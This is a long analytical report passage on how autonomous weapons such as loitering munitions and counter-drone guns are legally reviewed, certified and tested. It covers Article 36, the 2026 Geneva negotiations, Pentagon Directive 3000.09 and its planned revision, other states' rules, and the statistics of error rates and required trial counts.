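If some of the legal work can happen only after activation, Sari's Lieber Institute article gives designers three options.

The weapon can return control to an operator, together with the sensor information needed for a decision. Sari calls this operationally self-defeating because it slows the attack. That is true for an air-defence gun with four seconds to stop a missile, but it seems too strong for many of the weapons in this report. A loitering munition over a parked vehicle can often wait, and the turret already has a gunner. Where a data link works and time allows, having a human check the target is arguably feasible, and if so, the attacker may be obliged to do it.

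Another option is to delegate the task to the weapon. Current technology can match a radar signal, but Sari notes wide agreement that it cannot judge proportionality, because that requires weighing lives against military advantage in context. This problem rarely arose with older automated systems. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980, fires at incoming missiles and aircraft, usually with few civilians nearby.

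Alternatively, the weapon can disengage whenever an attack would raise a question it cannot handle. Sari considers this the least technically demanding option, but one that makes the weapon much less useful militarily. The weapon would have to withdraw even if the only expected incidental damage was to a civilian's parked car, since that too requires a proportionality assessment.

Disengaging may also be difficult. To withdraw when civilians are at risk, the weapon must detect them, and a camera cannot see a family inside the house behind the launcher. The rule replaces an impossible judgment with a difficult detection problem, in which every failure to detect civilians puts them in danger. A designer could reduce the danger by having the weapon treat every building as occupied, but it would then withdraw almost every time in a town.

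### Article 36 reviews

The duties described so far apply to particular attacks. Article 36 requires a legal review earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The review must determine whether using the weapon would be prohibited in some or all circumstances. A state that buys a weapon abroad must therefore conduct its own review, even if the seller has already done one.

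Most states are party to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Turkey are not. American forces review weapons under their own regulations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded the UN expert group in March that reviews are a legal obligation under Article 36. At the group's final session, according to the UN transcript, Turkey insisted that each state conducts reviews in accordance with its own obligations.

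It is not always obvious that ranking software needs a review. Sari finds that most definitions of a weapon system cover the weapon and the components directly necessary for it to operate, such as sensors and computers. A loitering munition cannot find targets without its software, so the software clearly counts. A turret gun, however, can fire with the ranking display switched off, so a state could argue that the display is only a decision-support system and review the gun without it. That would be a mistake if gunners in practice shoot at whatever the display ranks first.

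Reviewing most weapons requires little statistics. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can examine what the bullet does to a body, because the soldier is responsible for aiming at the right person. In an autonomous weapon, software does part of the targeting. The Protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, and whether users can direct an autonomous weapon depends partly on how often it confuses a lorry with a launcher. Its error rate is therefore legal evidence, as is the quality of the test that produced it. The munition from the earlier example might pass a review for use in areas with few lorries but fail one for use in towns, a difference that a single average over both would hide.

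A buyer may have difficulty getting the evidence. Turkey told the expert group that the group's report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. A buyer without access to either can still run its own trials, but it will struggle to judge how the weapon might behave in conditions those trials did not cover.

Reviewers also assume that the weapon will stay the same. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers at a January meeting wanted the Geneva text to require new training and technical support whenever developers modify an AI system, because such systems change continuously. New ranking weights and new signatures in Harpy's target library both change what a weapon may attack without altering its code. A review therefore has to cover the target library as well as the program, and lawyers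 and engineers have to agree beforehand which changes require another review.

### Turning the duties into tests

Legal duties bind people rather than weapons, so testers can only check whether a weapon performs its functions well enough for people to meet those duties. The table gives one possible requirement for each duty, and the certifying authority would have to fill in the numbers.

| Legal duty | What testers could check |
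|---|---|
| Gather information | The sensors detect a stated share of targets, and of people and civilian vehicles, at each range and in each type of weather |
| Assess its reliability | Of the matches reported at 95 per cent confidence, at least 95 per cent are right in every environment listed |
| Characterise the object in law | Lawyers have approved every entry in the target profile, and the weapon never engages anything that matches no entry |
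| Confirm the particular object | After a similar vehicle crosses the target's path, the weapon still follows the original |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | The weapon withdraws or asks the operator when people or civilian objects are within a stated distance |
| Choose the less dangerous target | Of two equally valuable targets, the weapon ranks the one further from civilians first |
| Cancel or suspend the attack | The weapon breaks off within a stated time after an order, or when the object no longer matches |

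Article 57(3) applies directly to how a system ranks targets. When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, it requires attackers to select the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. A score that multiplies military value by the probability of a correct match does not account for nearby civilians. It could rank a launcher beside a school above an identical one in a field because the camera had a slightly clearer view of the first. Testers can easily find this fault, but only if they think to place the same two vehicles in different surroundings.

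Proportionality is the hardest duty to convert into a test. The law sets no figure for how much civilian harm is excessive, so a commander or lawyer has to choose the distance in the table, and the test shows only whether the weapon stays within that limit. If the limit is 50 metres, a weapon that strikes with a child 60 metres away passes the test, but the attack may still be unlawful.

### What states agreed in Geneva

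The UN expert group's draft of June 2026 came fairly close to setting technical requirements. It would have required the critical functions of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". Sari's Lieber Institute article reads this as a threshold for delegation, meaning that a state may give a task to the weapon only if the operator can anticipate how the weapon will perform it and can account afterwards for what happened. Testers could check whether trained operators can anticipate the weapon's behaviour by showing them new scenes, asking which objects the weapon will attack, and comparing their answers with what it does.

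The same draft required a responsible chain of command, including "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". This wording brought the dispute between Sari and the ICRC into the negotiations, because it could mean that a person must be responsible for the assessment, as Sari prefers, or that no machine may perform any of it.

The text changed considerably in the last week. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair explained that one paragraph now required the weapons to be understandable. It had previously required states to ensure that people understand them, which the chair said was difficult. Some delegations objected that the paragraph used terms with no agreed meaning in the law of armed conflict, so the chair added explanations of what the terms required in this context. Armenia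 welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability and bias.

The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The chair presented it a week later and said that it contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that preparatory meeting, these measures are based on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". This principle is useful for a certifying authority, but it is much less specific than an error rate.

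Human control was more contentious. The peace organisation WILPF reported that the US delegation rejected the term "human control" at the March session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By September, the chair and the Turkish delegate were both using the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" explicitly describes only the judgment. This word order may well be a compromise with the US. Turkey added that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

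The wording on legal reviews seems to have become firmer. Acheson records complaints in January that the draft presented reviews, testing and training only as recommendations. On the evening of the adoption, Turkey listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that use "must", though it accepted those paragraphs only as restating duties that each state already has.

The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, contained a stronger provision, under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. This would have given a failed review a clear consequence. The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September, explaining that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states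 to adopt the earlier draft or a stronger one. After the adoption, Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result was well below its expectations.

At the review conference of 16 to 21 November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Some delegations rejected even the word "negotiate". Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop". The experts' two-year mandate includes recommending whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

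## Who approves such a weapon, and on what evidence

Any binding treaty from Geneva is at least two years away, so for now each country approves these weapons under its own rules. The United States publishes more of its rules than most countries do. To see how the US rules work, suppose a company offers the US Army a loitering munition that uses a thermal camera to find armoured vehicles, then ranks them. An operator sees the ranked list over a data link and picks a target. If the link fails, a backup mode lets the munition attack the highest-ranked vehicle inside an area the operator drew on a map before launch.

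### Whether the munition needs a senior review

The backup mode largely determines who must approve the munition. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

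Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, but only if they have no mode designed to work autonomously. If the company deleted the autonomous backup mode, the munition would not need that review, although a busy operator might still approve whichever target the system ranked first.

The directive counts some homing munitions as semi-autonomous even though they lock on to a target only after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only targets the operator has selected. The company could also argue that its munition qualified on this basis if units launched it only at vehicles they had spotted a minute earlier. Nobody could check this claim by examining the software, because it depends on how crews use the weapon.

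Some autonomous weapons are exempt too. An operator-supervised weapon needs no senior review if it defends a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks, and engages only equipment ("materiel targets"). Similar exemptions cover the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and the use of non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. An air-defence gun whose software handles nearly every step from detection to firing may therefore be exempt from the review required for the munition. This is reasonable for a gun that fires at missiles over the open sea, but less reassuring near an airport, because the exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to engage, and the gun could misidentify an airliner and kill the people aboard.

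An exempt weapon must still be tested, and its programme must document why the exemption applies. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews. The waiver clause covers only those reviews, and the duties to test the weapon and conduct a legal review appear elsewhere in the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply.

### What the reviewers look for

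The directive bans no type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, said it "lays out requirements" for such systems (Breaking Defense, 2023). In the first review, which covers the design and the plans, officials must verify that the design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also verify that the munition will finish its attack within the intended time and area, or else break off or request operator input. Its method of selecting and engaging targets must account for risks to non-targets, and the programme needs a realistic test plan and a preliminary legal review.

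Plans are enough at the first review, but by the second the programme must have tested the munition under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that operators can understand its controls. It needs a way to detect changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could cause failures. It must also have shown that it can reprogram the munition quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

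None of these requirements contains an error rate. The U.S. Department of Defense directive calls for programmes to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, and specifies that this does not mean never engaging targets. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The Pentagon may have set such thresholds without publishing them, but the company could not tell from the directive alone whether 1 wrong vehicle in 1,000 is good enough.

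The definition of failure is more demanding because it includes operator mistakes, jamming, spoofing and decoys. If the munition misidentifies an inflatable tank as a real one, the system has failed even though its code worked as designed, and the company cannot excuse the result by blaming the enemy.

### The approvals that every programme needs

The senior reviews come on top of the ordinary approvals, which apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well.

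System safety follows Military Standard 882E, which rates each hazard by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. Engineers can use records of similar fuses to estimate how likely a fuse is to fail, but new software has no such record. The standard therefore also rates software by how much control it has. Software that can cause harm before anyone could step in needs the most thorough analysis and testing, and software that only informs an operator needs less.

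In backup mode, the munition's ranking software belongs in the most demanding category. In normal mode it only gives operators a ranked list, so the safety team could argue for a lower category. That would be fair if operators really check the list, but if they approve nearly everything on it, the lower category understates the software's control. The safety team therefore needs evidence about how operators use the list as well as about the code.

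An official has to accept the cybersecurity risk of using the system on military networks by granting an authority to operate. An intruder who changed the munition's ranking weights could redirect its attacks without touching the classifier, so the security assessment should cover the files that hold those weights and the computers on which the company trains its models. Interoperability testers check whether the munition exchanges data correctly with other equipment. If a formatting error causes the munition to discard a message about a friendly tank's position, for example, the tank may stay on the list of targets.

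Because the munition flies, it may also need an airworthiness approval, which covers whether it can fly without endangering people below or other aircraft, but not whether it attacks the right target. Finally, lawyers review whether forces can use it lawfully, as other states do in their Article 36 reviews.

Under Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, the programme's developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Human review works well for a hand-written ranking rule, because a competent reader can see what a change does, but it is much less useful for a trained classifier, whose behaviour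 is hard to determine from its code.

### The guidebook's crosswalk

With so many approvals, two offices can easily each leave a problem in the trained model to the other. The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 includes a crosswalk, a table that matches the needs of different certifications with problems typical of machine learning. These problems are poor data quality, human-machine interaction, brittleness (sudden failure after a small change in the input), lack of robustness, vulnerability to an adversary, and weaknesses in the development pipeline (the tools and steps that turn data into a trained model).

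The following table applies the same idea to the imagined munition. The entries are examples for this weapon and do not reproduce the guidebook's table.

| Problem | A question about the munition | Approvals that need the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Did the training images include the lorries and tractors common where it will fly? | Safety, legal review |
| Human-machine interaction | Does the operator notice when a tractor heads the list? | Safety, senior review |
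| Brittleness | Does a slightly different camera angle change which vehicle comes first? | Safety |
| Robustness | Does the ranking hold up in rain and dust? | Safety, legal review, senior review |
| Adversarial vulnerability | How often does a decoy outrank a real vehicle? | Senior review, cybersecurity |
| Development pipeline | Could someone alter the training data unnoticed? | Cybersecurity, safety |

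Several offices can use the same test. A trial that places tractors among tanks gives the safety engineers a mishap rate and the lawyers evidence of whether the munition can distinguish civilian objects. But if the safety team measures 1 error in 1,000 on a dry range, the lawyers might rely on that figure for a town in winter. Each file would look complete, although nobody had tested the munition in the conditions the lawyers had in mind. The officials at a senior review could catch this because they see the whole programme. If a weapon is exempt from that review, somebody else needs to check that the test conditions match the intended use.

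The crosswalk is also only as useful as the tests behind it. The guidebook warns that frequent changes to a system make it harder to generalise from any one test. It leaves fuller guidance on verifying and accrediting data for a later edition, which is a significant gap for a classifier that depends on its training images.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from governance first to adoption first. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews to keep up with AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The law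 firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

The memorandum's order to move faster does not necessarily lower the standard of evidence. The memorandum also demands reliability, controllability and rigorous testing, according to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft. The standard applied in practice will depend largely on whether the Pentagon gives up speed or one of these other demands when they conflict.

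The deadline passed on 3 September. The Russian-language outlet RTVI, citing the Washington Post, reported in *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* that no revised directive had appeared by the end of that month. No public report of one had emerged by early December. The Pentagon could have approved a text without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The 2023 version therefore remains the best public guide to the rules, and it is too early to say what has changed.

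According to the Post's sources, American and Russian diplomats removed several requirements from the UN expert group's text in the final hours, including that these weapons work predictably and reliably and that a person check targets chosen by AI. The newspaper noted that the removed passages resemble parts of the Pentagon's directive. This hints at what the revision could change, but the evidence is weak because governments often reject in an international text what they are willing to keep in their own policy.

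Congress may write the directive's reviews into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, and require weapons to record their target selection data and logic, which would help investigators find out why the munition had ranked a tractor first. The bill's prospects are uncertain. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), negotiators were still trying in mid-November to reconcile it with the version the House had passed, and both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not enacted a compromise by then.

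### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

While the directive awaits revision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has shortened the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his memorandum of 28 September 2026 requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. The memorandum is meant to cut the time for an authority to operate from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review if neither the system nor its use has changed.

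According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, if another service or federal agency has already cleared a component or accepted a test result, officials must use that work to speed up the decision for a commander facing the same threat. When testing indicates low or manageable risk, they are to issue interim or conditional approvals while the remaining paperwork continues. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

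There is a serious case for approving such weapons quickly. Unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and some officials fear the drones are gathering intelligence. Suppose a base abroad suffers one drone attack a month, each attack injures two people on average, and a new gun would stop half the attacks. If approval took six months, about six people would be injured whom the gun would have protected. An official who counts only the harm the gun might do would overlook those injuries.

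But the calculation also needs an estimate of how often the gun would fire at a police helicopter or a light aircraft, and only testing can supply it. It therefore matters which part of the process gets shorter. If a request spends four months in a queue, or two services run the same trial, the Pentagon can save time without losing any evidence. The memorandum reduces such delays, but it also allows interim approvals, which let troops use the weapon before anyone has collected the rest of the evidence.

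Ten days may be enough for a lawyer to read a finished test report, but not to arrange a trial that the report left out. The ten days start only when the lawyer has the "necessary information", so a lot depends on whether the lawyer can insist that this includes error rates for the places where the gun will operate. The rule on reusing approvals raises a similar problem, because the software might mistake different objects for a drone at a desert outpost than at a base beside an airport, even though the threat may be the same.

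The rule on refusals also affects incentives, because an official who doubts a system must sign a document to reject it and may have to defend the decision to the task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected memorandum, dated 5 November, also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. An earlier version had given that role to a deputy general counsel. The reviews now pass through an organisation whose job includes removing delays.

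The memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety, as the department's release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer states. It applies only to counter-drone systems, not to the imagined munition. But many counter-drone guns are probably exempt from the senior review because they defend staffed bases against sudden attacks. The main checks on exempt guns are the ordinary approvals that Hegseth is accelerating.

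Pressure to move faster will probably spread beyond counter-drone weapons. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes, and a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin initial operations, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Senator Gallego's objections

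Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11 to object to a rushed revision of the directive. He warns that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questions whether 90 days is enough to analyse the effects of any changes. His questions include how the Pentagon would protect civilians in host countries and whether the group developing autonomous weapons has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

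The letter's most original argument is that an adversary would have a reason to make an American weapon kill civilians in an allied country, because the government there might then restrict US access to its bases or airspace. The adversary could do this by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. An error rate from ordinary trials is a poor measure of this danger. A munition might confuse a bus with an armoured vehicle once in 10,000 cases on a test range, but an enemy who found out what caused the error could reproduce it whenever it was useful.

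Supporters of speed can reply that the letter does not account for the soldiers whom a delay would leave unprotected, and that the present reviews could also miss the manipulation Gallego fears. Both points are fair, but the second supports better tests rather than shorter ones. The two sides could agree on a good deal, such as ending duplicate reviews. They mainly disagree over whether forces should receive a weapon before testers have tried seriously to deceive it.

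Evidence on how well the Pentagon follows its current guidelines gives Gallego some support. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and those on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office supporting these principles had filled only 3 of its 10 positions by February. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, the directive requires a monitoring arrangement before an autonomous weapon passes its second review, so the munition's programme manager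 should know whether it will be monitored.

### What other militaries publish

The United Kingdom's main rulebook for military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers everything from office software to weapons, and requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. British programmes also rely on a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A British version of the munition would need a safety case even if an operator approved every target. Under the American rules, by contrast, deleting one mode exempts a weapon from a whole review. The British approach avoids that sharp boundary but leaves more to the judgment of the people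 who accept the safety case.

NATO adopted six principles for responsible AI in 2021, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to detect and stop unintended behaviour. It later asked a review board to develop a certification standard. NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so a standard would mainly help allies understand each other's test results. The European Defence Agency, which supports cooperation among EU defence ministries, published a white paper on trustworthy military AI in 2025. The agency can recommend methods but cannot refuse a weapon. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military purposes.

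Much less is public about how other military powers approve such weapons. China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for weapons to remain under human control but does not describe an approval process. Russia has argued at the UN that existing law is sufficient, and Israel says that it conducts legal reviews. India published a framework in 2024 for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy. An outsider could not tell from these statements who could reject the imagined munition or what error rate would lead them to reject it. These countries' actual procedures may be stricter or looser than the public record suggests.

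### What civil aviation offers

Civil aviation has long certified software that can kill people if it fails. The traditional method traces each piece of code back to a written requirement. This doesn't work for a neural network, because none of its millions of learned weights corresponds to a particular requirement. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have therefore been preparing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025 and may have been published since.

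The draft applies to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data covers those conditions, and check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. The more serious the consequences of a failure, the more evidence they need. The munition's developers could adopt nearly all of this. They would then have to state, for example, whether their images include snow before anyone uses the weapon in winter.

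But records of past conditions can predict future ones much better for an airliner than for the munition, because aviation engineers do not normally have to deal with an enemy. An enemy who discovers that a type of decoy works will make more of them, whereas fog does not become more common because it confuses a camera.

The other difference is that the munition is supposed to cause harm. A crash is always a failure on an airliner, so engineers can work backwards from it to the software errors that could cause it. When the munition destroys a vehicle, the same output may be a success or a disaster depending on who was inside. Its developers need a separate account of which harm is intended, and aviation standards do not provide one. Falling back to a safe state is also harder for some weapons. A munition can break off its attack, but a gun that stops firing may let a missile through to the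 people it was defending.

### Whether anyone certifies the ranking

No authority appears to issue a certificate for target prioritisation. The closest US equivalent is a requirement, at the first senior review, that a weapon's target selection and engagement logic account for risks to non-targets. A reviewer could use it to ask how the weapon ranks a launcher beside a school against one in a field. But semi-autonomous weapons, which can be exempt from this review, may also prioritise targets, so the software most likely to influence an operator's choice can be fielded without it.

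The gap is wider for software that is not part of a weapon, because the directive does not cover it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. On this view, the ranking would come under review even if a different company built the munition. It is hard to decide which software to include, since a map that colours some vehicles red also affects what an operator attacks.

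Requiring a section on ranking in the existing safety and legal reviews, including for semi-autonomous weapons, would be more practical than certifying the ranking formula separately. A separate certificate would mean little by itself, because the order of the list also depends on the classifier, the camera and the unit's weights. The section would report how often a non-target comes first and who chose the weights.

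### Who should judge

The developer's engineers know the weapon best, including which images they used for training and where the model performed poorly, but their company earns money only if the Army buys it. The Army knows the mission and will bear the consequences of a bad weapon, but the programme office that manages the purchase has usually promised a delivery date that a failed test could delay.

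An independent tester has less to gain from a good result. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, approves operational test plans for major programmes and others under its oversight. A cheap munition might not come under that oversight, in which case the Army would mostly test its own weapon. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against enemies who adapt.

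Independent testers may not know enough about the model to find its weaknesses, so it is probably best to divide the work between them and the developer. The developer would hand over its data, known failures and earlier test results, and the independent testers would then measure the error rate on scenes the developer had never seen. A buyer without its own laboratory could rely on an ally's testers, provided it also ran some trials in the places where it expected to fight.

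A senior official, rather than the testers, should make the final decision and sign a document that states the error rate. The testers can establish that the munition puts a civilian vehicle first in 1 in 500 scenes, but whether that is acceptable depends on the value of the mission and the alternatives. The Pentagon says that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An operator can refuse a particular target but cannot measure the error rate during a battle, so the official who accepted that rate should share the responsibility.

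## How error rates are set, measured and demonstrated

Before accepting an error rate of 1 in 500, the official should ask whether the 500 are vehicles the camera saw, targets the software proposed, shots fired or whole missions, because the same weapon can have a low error rate by one of these measures and a high one by another. The official also needs to know how many trials were used to calculate the rate, and whether 1 in 500 is good enough.

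### The four possible outcomes

When the software decides whether an object is a target, it can accept a real target (a true positive), miss a real target (a false negative), reject a non-target (a true negative) or accept a non-target (a false positive). A confusion matrix is a table that counts these four outcomes. Suppose the turret's camera records 1,000 objects on a patrol, 20 of them military. The software accepts 95 per cent of the military objects and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the others.

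| | Software accepts | Software rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not military | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |

Recall, the share of real targets that the software accepts, is 95 per cent here. Precision, the share of accepted objects that are real targets, is 19 out of about 39, or 49 per cent. If a gunner sees only the accepted objects, about half of them will not be real targets.

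Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 97.9 per cent, but software that never accepted anything would score 98 per cent. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a similar example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which makes it almost perfectly accurate but useless. The guidebook also criticises the F1 score, a common way of combining precision and recall into one number, because it treats the two as equally important, which they are not for most missions.

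The software accepts objects whose confidence score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold in the example might cut recall to 70 per cent and the false-acceptance rate to 0.2 per cent. The software would then accept 14 real targets and about 2 other objects. Precision would rise to 88 per cent, but the software would miss 6 targets instead of 1. A test report should therefore give recall and the false-acceptance rate at the same threshold, and the certificate should fix that threshold. Otherwise a developer could quote recall at a low threshold and the false-acceptance rate at a high one.

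### How civilian traffic changes precision

The earlier example of launchers and lorries showed that precision falls as harmless objects become more common. The turret's software has the same recall and false-acceptance rate in every row of this table.

| Military objects per 1,000 | True nominations | False nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
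| 20 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 5% |

A test set with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles corresponds to the first row. The mix of vehicles also affects calibration, the match between the software's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the software is calibrated on such a test set, where 98 per cent of its nominations are right, it might show the gunner that figure on a patrol where only half are right. Correcting the figure requires an estimate of how common targets are in the area.

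To reach 95 per cent precision with 20 military objects per 1,000, the software could accept only about 1 of the 980 other objects. That is roughly the limit in the turret's invented certificate, and 20 times stricter than the 2 per cent in the example. With only 5 military objects per 1,000, precision would be about 83 per cent even at this limit.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent. These weapons operate near the top of the table, so a mediocre false-acceptance rate may do little harm. The ICRC also sees a trend towards loosening the limits on where such weapons are used and what they target. Looser limits would move the weapons down the table even if their software stayed the same.

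### Errors per object, nomination, engagement and mission

Suppose the gunner approves every real target and rejects nine out of ten false ones. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, since how well operators catch errors is a separate question. Under these assumptions, the patrol has four different error rates.

| Counted per | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian object seen | 19.6 of 980 accepted | 2% |
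| Target nominated | 19.6 of 38.6 false | 51% |
| Engagement | 1.96 of 20.96 against a non-target | 9% |
| Mission | Chance of at least one such engagement | 86% |

The last figure assumes the errors are independent, and it would be lower if they clustered. A loitering munition makes only one attack, so its rates per engagement and per mission are the same if it attacks on every flight. Both rates also depend on the ranking, because it determines which nominated target the munition attacks.

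Developers usually report the rate per object, because they can measure it without a gunner or a realistic patrol. A commander cares more about the last two rates, but calculating them requires assumptions about how much traffic the turret will meet and how careful the gunner is. The test report should state these assumptions next to the rates so that a reader can recalculate the risk for a busier road.

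### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose that testers show the turret a series of civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without an error is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below $p$, the testers need enough trials to make this chance no more than 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

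This gives 299 trials for a claim of less than 1 per cent and 2,995 for a claim of less than 0.1 per cent, as in the turret's certificate. Dividing three by the claimed error rate gives approximately the same numbers. If the turret makes one error, the testers need 473 trials for the 1 per cent claim and about 4,740 for the 0.1 per cent claim.

TechRadar reported a single success for the Swedish drone. Even if the trial was fair, by the same formula that result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a drone that succeeds only 5 per cent of the time.

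Showing that a weapon finds targets takes far fewer trials than showing that it leaves other objects alone. Testers can demonstrate a recall above 95 per cent with 59 tanks and no misses, about a fiftieth of the trials needed for the false-acceptance claim. A programme short of time could therefore have solid evidence that its weapon is useful long before it has comparable evidence that it is safe. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) notes that limited time and money often keep samples in military testing small.

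A good weapon can also fail such a test by bad luck. A turret with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half what the certificate allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,000. Developers therefore have a reason to ask for a longer test that allows a few errors.

They also have a reason to ask for another test, which is more dangerous. A turret with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 should fail, but it has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test. If it takes ten separate tests, its chance of passing at least once is 40 per cent. An authority that saw only the successful test would be misled, so it needs a record of every test.

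These numbers apply to one set of conditions. If the certificate sets the same limit for day and night, three range bands and three kinds of background, there are 18 combinations. Demonstrating the limit separately for each would take 53,910 trials in total. Testers can pool the combinations, but the claim then covers only the average over the mix they tested, and the turret could perform much worse than that at night.

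### Why video frames are not independent

Consecutive video frames don't count as independent trials, because if the software mistakes a tractor for a tank in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A developer therefore can't get 2,995 independent trials from two minutes of video, even though a camera recording 30 frames a second collects more frames than that.

Suppose testers drive a vehicle past the turret 100 times and save 30 frames from each pass. Statisticians describe how alike the results within a pass are with a correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if every frame in a pass gives the same result. With $N$ frames in total and $m$ in each pass, the number of independent trials that they are worth is roughly

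$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

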